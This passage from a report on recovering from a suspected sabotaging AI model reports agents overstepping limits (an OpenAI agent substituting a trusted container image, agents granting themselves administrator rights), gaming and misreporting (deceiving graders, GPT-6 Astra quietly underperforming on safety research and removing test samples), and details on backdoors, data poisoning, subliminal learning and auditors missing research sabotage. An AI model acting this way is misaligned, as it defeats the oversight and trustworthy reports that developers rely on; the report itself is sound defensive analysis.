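A similar check works for ordinary programs. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. The laboratory could rebuild its programs on a clean machine and compare the new copies with those from its old build servers. A difference would show that something on the old servers, or in the way the build ran, had affected the result.

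The method already works on a large scale for the Go programming language. Go's developers removed ten sources of variation, such as file paths that ended up inside the finished program. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Andrew Ayer has since independently checked more than 2,672 builds of Go's tools, and that every one matched.

Most companies would find this harder. *Kettle* (2026) notes that many production builds give different output each time, and that one varying component can break the guarantee for the whole program. A company whose builds have never been reproducible would see differences everywhere and could not easily tell which ones mattered. It could start with the login service and the monitors, and check programs with less access later.

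Somebody also has to compare the builds. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducible builds do not protect users by themselves, and that very few independent verifiers exist. For a clean-up, the second builder has to be independent of the suspect model, because two build servers that the model administered could produce matching builds even if both were corrupted.

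Reproducible builds can miss a backdoor, because a corrupted compiler could add the same one to both copies of the program being compared. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) recommends combining them with bootstrappable builds, in which developers build the compiler in stages from a very small program that people can inspect. It also recommends regular source code reviews, because neither technique can detect a backdoor in the source code.

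A provenance record shows where each program came from. Two common systems for this are SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which sets levels of protection for the record of a build, and in-toto, which has each participant sign a record of the step they carried out. Engineers can use these records to list every program that contains the suspect model's changes or passed through a compromised build server, and rebuild only those.

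| Check | What it shows if it succeeds | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The program matches the stated source, tools and instructions | The tools are honest and the second builder is independent | A flawed source, or a compiler that corrupts both copies |
| Diverse double-compiling | The compiler's executable matches its source | The second compiler does not share the corruption | A backdoor in the compiler's source |
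| Provenance record | Which source, machine and account produced a program | No intruder could sign false records | Harmful code from an authorised author |

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The XZ Utils case of 2024 shows how an authorised contributor can get past such checks. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, became a maintainer, and then released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor that could give access to some systems through their remote login service.

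Jia Tan hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public source repository, so reading the repository alone would not have revealed a working backdoor. Rebuilding the program from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, and a provenance record would have correctly named an authorised maintainer. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script.

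Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. An AI developer could look for similar traces by comparing the speed and network traffic of its current programs with those of known-good copies, though a more carefully written backdoor might not affect either.

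Reverting to an older version was also difficult. The Linux distribution Debian went back to version 5.4.5, which still contained earlier work by Jia Tan. One Debian developer counted at least 750 contributions by Jia Tan and suggested going back further, but other programs relied on functions that an older version would lack. Debian's choice was reasonable because the known backdoor was in the newer releases, but people still had to review the older contributions.

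### The substituted container image at OpenAI

In July, an OpenAI agent replaced a trusted container image belonging to CyberGym, a set of security tests. It began trying on 9 July and succeeded in making the package server store the agent's image under the trusted image's name. OpenAI says the agent did this so that the target machine in its own test would run the substitute, which would have let the agent run commands there and complete the task.

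A review of CyberGym's source code would not have revealed the substituted image, because the source was unchanged. OpenAI found no evidence that any job had run the substitute, but the strength of that finding depends on the records behind it. An investigator would want the package server's log of every request for the image after the substitution, and the hash of each image the machines ran. The hashes from the machines are more reliable here, because agents had administrator rights on the package server during parts of the incident and might have changed its logs. If the substitute's hash appeared in neither record, that would be strong evidence that no job ran it if both records were complete, but much weaker evidence if they had a gap of several days.

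After saving a copy as evidence, engineers can delete the cached image and fetch a new one from its original source. They can also prevent the same substitution by having each job request its image by hash, so that the job rejects any other image, even one with the same name.

### Code that has already left the company

Reverting a change inside the company does not affect copies that other people have installed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a malicious package from one of its models had run on 15 systems after it was published on PyPI, the public collection of Python software, during a misconfigured evaluation. Removing such a package from PyPI prevents new downloads from there, but it does not repair systems that have already run it.

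The developer has to tell the owners of those systems which versions were harmful, when they were available and what they did. If the package may have copied passwords or installed another program, updating it is not enough. The owners would also need to replace credentials and look for footholds, as the developer does on its own machines.

Finding every copy of a backdoored package is difficult because software spreads through caches, container images and other packages that include it. Download counts don't reliably show how many machines have the package, since one company may download it once and install it on a thousand machines, while automatic scanners download packages that nobody uses. Publishing a clean version with a higher version number helps users who update automatically, but users who have pinned the old version will keep it until someone tells them to change it.

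The developer should save a copy of the harmful package before asking anyone to remove it. Investigators can use the copy to work out what the package did, and other companies can use its hash to search their own systems for it. In July, OpenAI followed a controlled process to preserve and then remove the files its agents had left on a public storage service.

The laboratory should therefore list everything it published during the 90 days, including packages, container images and updates to customers' software. Engineers should check these releases alongside the most sensitive internal code, even if the changes look minor. They can still correct a mistake in internal code a month later, but by then a harmful release may be running on machines whose owners the laboratory cannot identify.

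## Deciding which safety research still stands

Deleting a false research result does not end its harm the way removing a backdoor from every program does, because the harm comes through the people who believe the result. In the earlier example, deleting the file would not bring back the backup tool that managers cancelled. Staff have to find out whether the conclusion was right, and then reconsider each decision based on it.

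Sabotage is even harder to find when it makes a good idea look bad. If the model reported that a new way of detecting deceptive models had failed, the researchers probably dropped the method, so there is no faulty tool for users to complain about. All that remains is a short report of a failed experiment, similar to what an honest test of a bad idea would have left.

The hypothetical laboratory has 120 research results from the suspect period. It can have experts audit them, repeat the work independently, or throw the results away.

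### Ten projects and 25 auditors

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well auditors can tell sabotaged research from honest research. The team, mostly from Redwood Research, chose ten new AI safety questions, each small enough to answer in under two weeks. Because the questions were new, neither people nor models could look up the answers.

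One human researcher played a future AI saboteur. The researcher first answered all ten questions as well as possible, then started nine of the projects again, this time aiming for a wrong main conclusion. Three of the nine were sabotaged twice, which gave ten honest records and twelve sabotaged ones. Each record contained the final report, the code, the results, and a log of file changes and commands.

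Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, between three and six for each record. They knew only that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. For each record, an auditor had 90 minutes of active work and received two audits written by an AI model. Auditors could use other AI agents, rerun the code and try new experiments, with no limit on computing costs. At the end, they gave a probability of sabotage and five specific guesses about how the researcher might have done it.

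The main measure of the auditors' success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged record gave a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen audit of an honest record, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The auditors scored 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), which is compatible with both guessing and moderate skill. On average, their probabilities were slightly less accurate than a constant answer of 50%.

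Auditors did little better at finding out what was wrong. The researcher had planted 33 flaws, 17 of them major, meaning the main conclusion would stay badly distorted unless someone corrected them. Counting each flaw once for every person who audited its record gives 155 chances to identify one. Auditors fully identified the flaw in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14, and missed it in 114. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were missed by everyone who audited their records. In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records, the auditor found no major flaw.

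The flaws were of ordinary types that also occur in honest projects: unsuitable experimental designs, coding errors, selective reporting, and experiments that tested a different question from the intended one.

Finding one flaw can also give false confidence. One project tested whether a model could learn to predict how further training would change another model's behaviour. The honest version found that it could, while the sabotaged version reached a much more negative conclusion. All five auditors of the sabotaged version at least partly identified a badly chosen training setting, but none noticed that the researcher had also tested too narrow a range of behaviours and used a poor measure of success. A laboratory that corrected only the training setting might still have abandoned a method that works.

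Another project tested whether an attacker could hide an unwanted behaviour in training data. One sabotaged version left out a technique that was within the scope of the question and had worked in the honest version, so it reported that the attack failed. A developer who believed this would think its defences were better than they were. One of three auditors identified the omission, but even that auditor put the chance of sabotage below 50%. Omissions were also the hardest flaws to spot in the earlier experiment on written reasoning.

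### How the AI auditors compared

Shenoy and colleagues also gave the records to nine AI models working alone. Each model audited every record twice, under two sets of instructions, and could not run experiments. In the scores below, partly identifying a flaw counts for half credit.

| Auditor | Major flaws, one audit | Major flaws, two audits combined | Minor flaws, one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
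| People with AI help | 25% | 38% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 56% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 47% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26% | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 32% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 24% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 15% | 9% |

The best models were probably better auditors than the people. GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.73. Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, while people fully identified 17%. But there were only ten projects, and the 95% intervals for the differences between people and each of the three leading models all include zero.

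During a clean-up, the models near the top of the table may be the ones the developer has just withdrawn. A developer that fell back from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.6 would halve its score on major flaws. Claude Sonnet 5 found fewer flaws than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model isn't always a better auditor. When staff test a fallback model with planted flaws, they should therefore plant them in research records as well as code.

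AI auditors might do better if they can run experiments. Shenoy and colleagues report that in *ResearchArena*, an earlier 2026 study by Libon and colleagues, monitors detected more sabotage when they could run and probe what an agent had produced, though some attacks still got past them. *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (Gan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well auditors find sabotage in machine learning code. Shenoy and colleagues warn that earlier tests used code from published work, so a model may remember the correct result from its training. A fallback model that did well on such a test could do worse on a laboratory's unpublished research.

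Several short audits may be a better use of people's time than one long one. Three 30-minute audits by different people scored 39% on major flaws when combined, compared with 25% for a single 90-minute audit. These figures hold only if somebody can pick out the correct suggestions, which would take work. On sabotaged records, 195 of the 259 suggestions for which auditors stated their confidence matched none of the planted flaws. Auditors were only slightly more confident in the suggestions that matched a flaw (median 30%) than in those that didn't (median 20%).

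### How far the experiment applies to an AI saboteur

All the sabotage came from one person, who already knew the honest results. A real model would often have to sabotage a study without knowing what an honest one would find. That is a serious handicap, because when researchers predicted the results of six of the projects, only 40% of their predictions were fully correct. A model that guessed wrong might push a result in the direction it would have gone anyway, or produce something implausible. Honest results also often surprise experts, so a surprising result is only weak evidence of sabotage.

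In another respect the researcher had a harder task than a real saboteur, because the researcher had to attack every project assigned, while a real saboteur could work honestly on most projects and sabotage only those where the flaw would be hard to see. Among the attacks the researcher rated, no person or model even partially identified any of the flaws in the two that seemed hardest to catch. People were still somewhat suspicious of those records, with an AUROC of 0.75, but two attacks are far too few to rely on.

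The experiment gives little sign that practice or experience improves auditing. Auditors learned the truth after each audit, but their later audits were not clearly better than their earlier ones. People who reported more experience in machine learning or AI safety did not clearly do better either. These comparisons are weak because many participants completed only a few audits, so more practice and experience might still help.

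### Thirty-eight flags for three sabotaged results

Suppose that 6 of the laboratory's 120 results are sabotaged and its auditors perform like those in the experiment. The laboratory flags a result when an auditor's estimate of the probability that it was sabotaged reaches a chosen threshold.

| Threshold for flagging a result | Sabotaged results flagged | Honest results flagged | Sabotaged results missed |
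|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.9 of 6 | 84 of 114 | 1.1 |
| 54% | 3.1 of 6 | 35 of 114 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 1.3 of 6 | 23 of 114 | 4.7 |

At the middle threshold, auditors detect 51% of the sabotaged results and wrongly flag 31% of the honest ones. They flag about 38 results, of which about three are sabotaged, and miss about three other sabotaged ones. If the laboratory picked 38 results at random, it would expect to find about two sabotaged ones, so auditing finds only about one more.

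If an audit flags a result, the chance that the result is sabotaged rises from 5% to about 8%, while a clean audit lowers it to 3.6%. Neither change is large enough to decide whether a safeguard should depend on the result.

At a stricter threshold of 70%, auditors in the experiment flagged 22% of sabotaged records and 20% of honest ones, so a flag would barely help distinguish between them. A lower threshold catches most of the sabotage but flags about three-quarters of the laboratory's research.

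False alarms are a bigger problem when sabotage is rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of results were sabotaged, only 1.6% of the results flagged at a 50% threshold would be sabotaged. They treat this as an illustration, because auditors who expected little sabotage would probably judge records differently.

The auditors' specific suggestions are more useful than their overall suspicion because someone can check them. For example, an engineer can correct a faulty scoring program and see whether the conclusion changes.

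### Whether models sabotage research unprompted

The figure of six sabotaged results is an assumption, and evidence about current models suggests that it would usually be too high. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models that nobody had told to sabotage anything. Shenoy and colleagues report that the study found no spontaneous sabotage in the deployments tested, but that models sometimes continued sabotage already under way in the records they were given. A fallback model that takes over a half-finished project could likewise continue sabotage begun by the suspect model, so it is safer to restart such projects.

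Test results depend on which situations researchers include. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. The scenarios differ in whether the research is about safety and whether it could lead to changes in the model doing the work. If a model behaves worse only when the research could lead to its own replacement, a test without that condition would miss the problem.

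In November 2026, OpenAI reported a related problem in real use. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* says the company first noticed it on 20 August, when researchers found GPT-6 Astra giving up on workable solutions and citing nonexistent technical obstacles. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, but names, comments and documentation presented one task as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the scored items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. Refusals explained little of Astra's gap, which was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI removed refusals and runs in which the model's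 reasoning contained a decision to withhold help.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. The gap shrank to 0.75 points when the company also removed every run in which the model had expressed even brief ethical doubt. Excessive caution is the simplest explanation, though OpenAI could not rule out motives that did not appear in the model's reasoning. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks the model is uncomfortable with work such as training other models to break rules. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help.

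Nanda's objection matters most for a clean-up. People can see and fill the gap left by an open refusal, but if a model quietly makes a poor attempt and reports that a method failed, researchers may believe it. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra removed some test samples from a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why, which could make the evaluation misleading even if there was no intent to mislead.

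The hypothetical lab has also caught its model in deliberate sabotage, so averages from models that behaved well in tests are a poor guide. The lab could run matched tasks like OpenAI's on the suspect model while it is sealed off from the network. A clear gap in results between the matched tasks would be a reason to doubt the model's reports that safety methods failed. Finding no gap would be less informative, because the model might recognise the test.

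### Auditing, repeating and discarding

Repeating a study means answering its question without relying on the original work. Suppose each repetition takes one researcher two weeks, the upper limit for the projects in the experiment, and an audit takes 90 minutes.

| Approach | Working time for all 120 results | What it can show | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 180 hours, plus writing reports | A specific flaw that someone can check | Whether the conclusion is right if nobody finds a flaw |
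| Independent repetition | 9,600 hours, plus computing costs | Whether somebody else reaches the same conclusion | Why two results differ, and whether anyone intended it |
| Discarding | Almost none at first | Nothing about the conclusion | Which decisions were wrong, and what to believe instead |

Repeating a study can expose a false conclusion even if nobody finds the flaw behind it. Suppose that a repetition reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time and that all 114 honest results are correct. About 11 honest results would fail to repeat, along with about five of the six sabotaged ones. Roughly a third of the results that failed to repeat would be sabotaged, compared with 8% of those the auditors flagged. The 90% is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower for difficult questions.

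Rerunning the suspect model's code takes much less work than repeating the study from scratch. It can reveal that the model invented or altered its figures, but not that the experiment was badly designed, because the same code will produce the same misleading result. The person repeating a study should therefore get the original question and the reason for asking it, but not the report or the code.

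Shenoy and colleagues suggest having a weaker AI repeat the experiment without seeing the original results, then use its own findings to audit the original record. They did not test the idea or measure its cost. It seems promising for a fallback model, because the model would have something to compare the record with and would be less likely to follow the suspect model's reasoning.

If the fallback model gets a method to work after the suspect model reported that it failed, the original report was probably wrong. If the fallback model also fails, the method may be bad, or the model may not be good enough to make it work. A human expert should therefore review the most valuable methods that failed both times before the laboratory abandons them.

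When two results disagree, the newer one is not necessarily right, so the laboratory needs a third attempt or a close comparison of the two designs. It can also rerun an important experiment with small changes, such as different training data or a different measure of success. A result from honest work should usually survive changes irrelevant to the question, while one that depends on a single unusual choice deserves a closer look.

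Discarding a result is reasonable when it is easy to replace or when nobody has used it. Throwing out all 120 results would lose about 114 honestly produced ones, which could do harm. If one of them correctly showed that a monitor misses a type of attack, the laboratory would lose that warning. When the laboratory discards a negative result, it should also treat the question as open. Otherwise people will still remember that somebody tried the idea and it failed.

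### Starting with the decisions

The laboratory should start with the decisions that depend on its research, because repeating all the work would take too long and auditing it all would resolve too little. Staff can search planning documents for references to the 120 results and ask managers what persuaded them to adopt, change or cancel each safeguard. Asking managers matters because people often act on a result they heard about in a meeting without ever citing it.

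The numbers below are invented, with 80 hours for each repetition and three 30-minute audits for each audited result.

| Order | What depends on the result | Results | What staff do | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safeguard that is in use or that managers removed | 10 | Repeat all 10 | 800 hours |
| 2 | A claim that a model is safe to use or to train further | 15 | Repeat all 15 | 1,200 hours |
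| 3 | A decision to drop a promising idea | 25 | Audit all 25 and repeat 8 | 678 hours |
| 4 | Only other studies | 30 | Audit all 30 | 45 hours |
| 5 | Nothing so far | 40 | Mark as unverified | Almost none |

The total is about 2,700 hours, less than a third of the time needed to repeat everything. Within the top group, staff should start with any result that led the laboratory to trust the monitors it now uses on its fallback model, because the rest of the clean-up relies on those monitors.

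The laboratory can act before a suspect study is repeated. If managers switched off a monitor because of the study, they can switch it on again the same day. Running an unnecessary monitor for two weeks would probably do little harm compared with missing an attack. For the same reason, staff can suspend a claim that a model is safe while they check the claim.

People who know the field can rank the dropped ideas by how valuable they would be if they worked, ignoring how badly they did when the suspect model worked on them. The top eight are worth testing again even if auditors find nothing wrong with the original work. Otherwise some of the worst sabotage could go undetected, because nobody has a practical reason to return to an idea that seems to have failed.

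A result used only in other studies can move up the list. If a suspect result supplied the test set for five later studies, and managers relied on one of those studies to choose a safeguard, the original result belongs in the top group. Staff have to trace the later studies that used a result until they reach either a decision or a study that nobody used.

### How long retracted medical trials stay in use

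Medicine has examples of people correcting an original study but not the work that depends on it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, examined 1,330 retracted randomized trials. Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after publication, and a quarter after more than seven years.

A search of later papers that cited these trials found 847 systematic reviews that had included the trials' data in their calculations. Systematic reviews combine the results of earlier studies, and doctors' guidelines often rely on them. The retracted trials had seriously distorted the conclusions of 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those 68.

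Retraction did little to fix this. Only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected afterwards, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Papers can also keep citing a retracted study as valid. *Post retraction citations in context* describes a 2010 paper on leadership that its journal retracted in 2014 for falsified data. All 23 citations examined from the next two years used its findings as support.

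As well as attaching a warning to a suspect report, the laboratory should therefore contact the person responsible for each decision based on it and record what that person changed. This is easier inside a company than in medicine, because managers can require an answer and the laboratory may have most of the relevant documents.

Xu and colleagues also recalculated the combined results without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of cases, and whether it was statistically significant changed in 16%. Because most conclusions survived, dependent work should be rechecked before it is discarded. But conclusions based on fewer studies were more likely to change, and an AI company may choose a safeguard on the strength of a single study. The company should expect the loss of a study to overturn its decisions more often than it would overturn the conclusions of a 20-trial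 review.

### The data and plans a check depends on

An auditor can check only the data that somebody kept. Trials submitted to the medical journal *Anaesthesia* provide some evidence of how much the raw data matter. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, found false data in 14% of more than 500 of these trials. Among the trials for which he reviewed individual patient data, the figure was 44%, according to *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*. The trials with patient data may have differed in other ways, but a summary table gives an investigator much less to examine.

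It is best to collect such data before anyone uses the result. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how the journal *Anaesthesia* asked authors for anonymised patient data and statistical code while their trials were still under review. An AI laboratory could similarly require that a result's data and code be in protected storage before the result influences a safeguard.

The most important data from a safety experiment are the tested models' individual answers, before any program scored or filtered them. Staff can rescore these answers with a program that the suspect model did not write. If the suspect model saved only averages, staff would have to repeat the experiment. They also need the exact datasets, the settings for each run, the saved versions of any models trained during the experiment, and every version of the code.

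Abandoned and failed runs belong in the record too. In the project with the badly chosen training setting, the saboteur had compared different settings late on, and the results led auditors directly to the problem. An agent that could delete unwelcome runs would remove this kind of evidence. The experiment's logs also omitted conversations with coding agents and some versions of large files.

The laboratory needs two records. The first is the research question and the reason for asking it, which a person wrote down before the suspect model started. Auditors can use this to see whether the final report answers a different question. The second is a dated plan that lists which methods the model will compare, how much data it will use and how it will measure success. A later change to the plan may be sensible, but auditors will know to ask about it.

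Fixing the research plan in advance may also make some sabotage harder. Shenoy and colleagues had planning notes for ten sabotaged records. Seven of those records included major flaws that the researcher devised only after seeing the honest result. A model that had to commit to a plan before running anything would have less chance to adapt its methods to reach a chosen answer. It could still make a deliberately poor effort, which does not require knowing the true result.

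With records from every project, staff can also look for patterns that no single audit would show. In 2012 Carlisle examined one researcher's trials as a set and found that the differences between patient groups were very unlikely to have come from proper random assignment. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* reports that an investigation led to 172 retractions. The laboratory could similarly compare the suspect model's safety projects with the model's other research. If the model consistently gave safety methods fewer training runs than other methods, or gave up on them sooner, its reports of failed safety methods would deserve another look, even if each one seemed reasonable by itself.

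## Tracing poisoned training data into successor models

An AI developer can't remove a document from a model that has already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of examples, and each adjustment builds on the earlier ones, so staff can't find and delete the weights that hold what the model learned from one document. They have to establish which models, including the fallback model, learned anything from the suspect model, and then decide whether to repair each one or go back to an earlier copy.

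### How one model shapes another

Text is the most visible route. Developers often have one model write practice questions, worked answers or records of agents at work, and then train another model on this synthetic data. Training a new model (the student) to reproduce the answers of an older one (the teacher) is called distillation. Companies use it to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one, which might later look like a suitable fallback.

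A suspect model leaves less evidence in the training data if it graded a successor's work than if it wrote documents the successor trained on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the suspect model was the grader, the successor wrote the attempts itself, so a search for documents written by the suspect model would find nothing.

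*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who gave a model a chosen bias just by selecting which examples to keep from an ordinary collection. A suspect model that only filtered a dataset could therefore have influenced every model trained on that dataset.

The suspect model may also have built the training environments, which consist of tasks, tools and programs that score the results. If a scoring program accepts forged answers, the successor learns to forge them. At the invented laboratory, such flaws would be among the 700 changes to training code.

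A successor can also start from the suspect model's weights. Before its own training begins, such a derivative model already has everything the suspect model learned, including any backdoor.

### Habits that training rewarded by accident

None of these routes requires a model to intend harm. The model behind most of the July attack had trained while the agents' unintended message board existed. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from its training runs and found that cheating had become more common as training went on.

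In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to where the original was stored and copied it. In another, an agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value. Its interface had no control for this, so it gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Both agents earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in later attempts.

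Agents probed infrastructure they were not supposed to touch more often as one of the training runs progressed. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, increased sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of legitimate training with a teamwork tool.

Staff can usually trace cheating habits, because they appear in many training episodes and agents may describe them openly. OpenAI's agents, for example, wrote explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders. Engineers can rescore old episodes with a corrected grader and count how many were rewarded for cheating. They also have to repair the tasks, or the next model will learn the same habits from them.

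Deliberate poisoning could be much harder to trace. A capable model might make a few hundred poisoned documents look ordinary, and its successor might behave normally until a trigger appeared. The rising rates at OpenAI are evidence of accidental reward, but they provide little evidence of whether any model has tried to plant something in its successor.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. Four days later it shut down the further checkpoint mentioned earlier. OpenAI does not say how many derivatives there were, or whether it counted models trained on the main model's output but not built from its weights as derivatives. A developer that stopped only models built from the suspect weights would leave models trained on the output running.

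### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount.

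The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this dilution made little difference. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

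The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results may not carry over exactly to the laboratory's successor model. A strong model in 2026 probably has far more than 13 billion parameters, and a complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging one kind of research, might take more examples to teach than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But they considered outsiders who can slip only a few documents into a training set,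 whereas a suspect model that wrote 10 million documents could have poisoned far more than 250.

### What a sample of the documents can reveal

If 250 of the laboratory's 10 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 contains 0.25 of them on average. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. A larger sample is more likely to contain one. These figures are based on a reader spending one minute on each document and recognising a poisoned one.

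| Documents read | Chance of at least one poisoned document | Poisoned documents found, on average | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22% | 0.25 | 167 hours |
| 50,000 | 71% | 1.25 | 833 hours |
| 120,000 | 95% | 3 | 2,000 hours |

Fifty engineers could read 120,000 documents in a week. If they found three poisoned documents, staff could search the whole set for whatever the three had in common. Finding none would be weaker evidence than the 95% suggests, because readers would notice gibberish but might easily pass a well-written answer that recommends slightly unsafe code.

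The fallback model can read all 10 million documents. False alarms in code take up engineers' time, but training documents are easier to replace, so the laboratory can delete everything the model flags without reading it. If the fallback model performed as well as the models that used a list of error types in the experiment on written reasoning, it would catch 79% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag 20% of the others. The laboratory would lose two million clean documents and keep about 52 poisoned ones, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the poisoning experiment.

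That margin disappears if the suspect model poisoned more documents. With 1,000 poisoned, the same filter would leave 210. Staff don't know how many the model poisoned, and it could have learned what the fallback model overlooks. Discarding all 10 million documents is therefore safer than relying on the filter, at least for a successor that will have access to important systems.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

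A filter can also miss harmful documents that look like harmless ones, as Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait, then trained a student model on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They also found that a teacher trained to misbehave broadly could pass on its misbehaviour through numbers.

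Gisler and colleagues tried the same with ordinary sentences. Their teacher, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. After training on 10,000 of the remaining examples, a student preferred dolphins 19 points more often than a student whose teacher had no preference. The effect was 11 points for eagles, two to three points for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

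The preference transferred even through sentences that contradicted it. When a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student model still came to prefer dolphins, by 18 points. Searching for documents that praise the suspect model may therefore miss a hidden loyalty to it.

Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that transfer between different models is possible when the questions cover many subjects. Draganov and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a dataset of concise answers that passed biases between model families, an effect they call phantom transfer.

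There is also good evidence that subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the open models they tested, the effect depended on how many weights they added and disappeared when they trained all the original weights instead.

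The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. One student trained to continue number sequences named wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training. With an empty prompt, it named wolves in 13%, close to the 9% measured before training.

If large models behave the same way, training all of a successor's weights makes it less likely to pick up hidden traits from unrelated numbers. But Nief and colleagues tested small models, and mainly for animal preferences. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B picked up a preference for tigers from paraphrased text. Natural language may therefore carry traits that number sequences do not, and most of what the suspect model wrote for the laboratory would be natural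 language.

### Filtering the data

In the most relevant test of filtering, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of agents at work. In some, the agent took a harmful step, such as stopping another agent's program. Gemini then removed the harmful steps. Dixit trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, another open-weight Meta model, on different versions of the data and put them in a fictional situation where they could leak confidential information.

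| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless records that Gemini wrote from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmless records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the start | 11.0% |
| A public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the tendency was spread through the records, either in their wording or in the order of the actions, but the experiment cannot show which. It was also limited to one model, LoRA training, and a single prompt for each situation. In separate tests of scheming, none of the models misbehaved.

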